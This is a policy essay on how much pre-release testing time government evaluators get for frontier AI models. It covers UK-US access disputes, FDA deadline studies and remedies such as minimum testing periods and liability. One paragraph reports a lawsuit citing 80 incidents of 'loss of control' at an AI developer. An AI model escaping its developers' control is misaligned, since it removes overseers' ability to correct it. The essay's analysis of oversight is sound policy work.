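A rule that favours one government's testers can leave another's with less time. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK's AI Security Institute access beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had the model.

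Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint, a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners got the models. That aim is reasonable, because a model that finds security flaws gives an advantage to whoever gets it first. The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy either allowed British testing after US testing or was less consistent than the official suggested.

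The administration then reversed its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

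Narayan credited weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including meetings at Dumfries House in Scotland and the UN, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution is justified because the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

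Whether the two governments test at the same time or in turn matters even when both eventually get the model. Suppose American agencies get a checkpoint on 1 June and use all 30 days. If the British institute has to wait for them, it starts its 20 business days of testing on 1 July and finishes on 28 July. If it also starts on 1 June, it finishes on 26 June. A developer that wants to launch in early July can therefore give both governments their full testing time only if they test at the same time. Otherwise it will be tempted to give the second government only a few days, or no access at all.

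Testing at the same time adds risk because more people handle an unreleased model. The two governments could reduce this risk by having the British team work on computers that the developer controls and by agreeing to report dangerous flaws to the developer immediately.

### What happened with drug-review deadlines

Medicine offers some evidence on how deadlines affect safety reviews. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies in the US have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has aimed to review drugs by set deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn investigated whether drugs approved just before a deadline turned out to be less safe.

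A study compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The deadlines had caused approvals to bunch up in the final weeks, and the drugs approved in those two months had more problems once they were on sale.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
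| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Even with an odds ratio of 5.5, most of these drugs may have been safe. If, for illustration, 2% of drugs approved at other times were withdrawn, the ratio would imply that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence interval is wide, so the true figure could be anywhere from under 3% to about 36%.

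FDA staff challenged the study in a letter to the journal that published it, reporting errors in the data and saying that the agency's own records did not support the association. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their main finding. The dispute matters because there were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs between groups can change the result considerably. Difficult applications may also take longer to review and carry more risk. If so, they would cluster before the deadline and lead to more problems later even if nobody had rushed.

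The study applies best to limits on review time, such as the "up to 30 days" in the American order. An agency that finds something ambiguous on day 28 will be under pressure to settle it by day 30. A planned launch date can have the same effect inside a company, as when OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. The study gives much less support to a minimum testing period, because the FDA's deadlines capped review time and nobody tested the effect of guaranteeing more.

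When the FDA ran out of time, it could also refuse to approve a drug or ask the company for more evidence. AI evaluators lack that power, and under the American order the developer can release its model regardless of what the agencies have found.

### Removing the gain from hurrying

In the earlier example, the two competing companies hurried because each one's gain from launching first was larger than its share of the expected damage. A remedy works if it makes hurrying unprofitable or impossible for both.

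A fixed minimum testing period protects testing time most directly. If two competing companies can't launch until an evaluator has had 20 business days, neither gains by cutting the test to five. The rule has to apply to both, and breaking it has to cost a company more than it earns. Suppose a company gains $280 million by skipping a test, because it launches 28 calendar days sooner and each day is worth $10 million. If its yearly revenue is $40 billion, the largest European fine, 3% of revenue, would be $1.2 billion. That fine would deter the company only if it thought its chance of paying the full amount was above 23%. A regulator that can block the launch until testing is finished wouldn't have to rely on the company's estimate of that chance.

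Such a rule is unlikely to become federal law in the US soon. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so even if every Democrat voted for a testing minimum, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects broader support for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring "kill switches". Incident reports would help testers decide what to look for but wouldn't give them more time to test.

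A minimum testing period triggered by a model's capabilities would spare harmless updates, but it would give developers a reason to test weakly, since a low score would excuse them from the wait. The American order partly avoids this by letting the NSA decide which models are covered. Another solution is to base the trigger on general benchmarks, because developers want high scores on them for marketing. If a company advertises a model as its best yet, the full testing period should apply. That would be simple to enforce, though regulators would also need a separate trigger for individual dangerous skills.

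Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, but a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident caused $1 trillion of damage and the company had $100 billion, it would bear at most a tenth of the damage. In the example, it would need to bear three-quarters for waiting to be the better choice. Claims also take a long time, and a victim may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker.

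California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how strong the commercial pressure to release models quickly is. Attorney general Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. If the state wins, all developers will see rushing as more expensive. Lawsuits can also discourage testing, because a worrying result becomes evidence that the company knew of a danger. Courts or legislators could counter this by treating a skipped or shortened test as evidence of negligence.

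Joint pacing, in which companies agree to slow down together, needs no new law. Both companies in the example would gain from such a deal, as long as each could check that the other was complying. They could mostly do this if both published the five dates listed in the first section for every release. The accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could negotiate a deal at those meetings. But a company outside the agreement could still rush its releases, and companies worried about competition law might want the government to request a common minimum first.

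A minimum testing period enforced by a regulator does more than the other remedies to remove the advantage of rushing, and a capability trigger limits the burden by applying the rule only to models that reach a set level of capability. Liability is a useful addition because it also penalises companies that test for the required time but ignore the findings. Joint pacing can be arranged soonest, but it is also the easiest remedy for companies to abandon.

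### Objections to a minimum

A minimum testing period, like the waiting periods proposed for internal use, could pass with nobody testing anything or with an evaluator waiting for a larger quota. The rule should therefore count only days on which the evaluator has working access under agreed conditions. AEF-1 could serve as a starting point for those conditions. The rule should also let an evaluator finish early if it confirms in writing that it has no more useful tests to run.

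Most of the testing can happen before the model is finished, which addresses another objection developers will raise, that four weeks is a long time to hold back a finished model. Suppose a rule requires 20 business days of testing, with only the last five on the final version. In the invented release, engineers finish that version on 9 June. The evaluator would start on an earlier checkpoint on 19 May, switch to the final version the day it is finished and deliver its results on 15 June. With the same pauses for the decision and the launch, the model would come out on 18 June, one day later than planned instead of 22.

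#### Rivals abroad

Another objection is that a minimum testing period would help foreign competitors, especially Chinese ones. If every American launch came four weeks later, the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI measured would shrink by about a month. Later releases would not shrink it further, as long as companies could keep training the next model during the tests. A delay of a day or a week would barely change the lead.

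A country can also apply its minimum to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does. This protects local companies from competition with untested imports. But it can't stop a foreign company from launching first in other markets, so an American rule would work better if other large markets adopted similar rules.

#### Too few evaluators

The chairs who drafted the European chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Suppose it covers ten companies, each makes five major releases a year, and each release needs a separate evaluation for each of the code's four named risks. That makes 200 evaluations a year. If each evaluation takes four people 20 business days, the total is 16,000 working days a year, or about 73 people working 220 days each.

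The field could probably find 73 people, but the work wouldn't arrive evenly. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If those models had needed the same few virologists in the same month, some of the testing would have had to wait. Developers could reduce delays by booking evaluators months ahead and telling them their expected dates in confidence. Governments could pay for spare capacity, which would cost much less than a delayed launch.

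Regulators need more staff as well. The European chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pointed to the AI Security Institute's high pay and fast recruitment as an example. Without enough experts, the Commission can't tell whether ten days of testing was enough for a particular model.

#### When the minimum becomes the norm

Developers may come to treat a minimum as the normal amount of testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations for frontier AI around the world. That influence would help evaluators who now get three days, but it would harm those who need two months if developers could refuse every request for more time by saying that 20 days is the standard.

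The number will also go out of date as agents take on longer tasks. The European chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years, but a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

The rule could extend the testing window by ten business days if the model's scores are still rising when the 20 days end, or if the evaluator has found a serious problem it can't yet explain. The evaluator would have to show the regulator its results to get the extension, so it couldn't delay a launch merely by working slowly. A developer could avoid most extensions by giving evaluators a large token quota and an early checkpoint.
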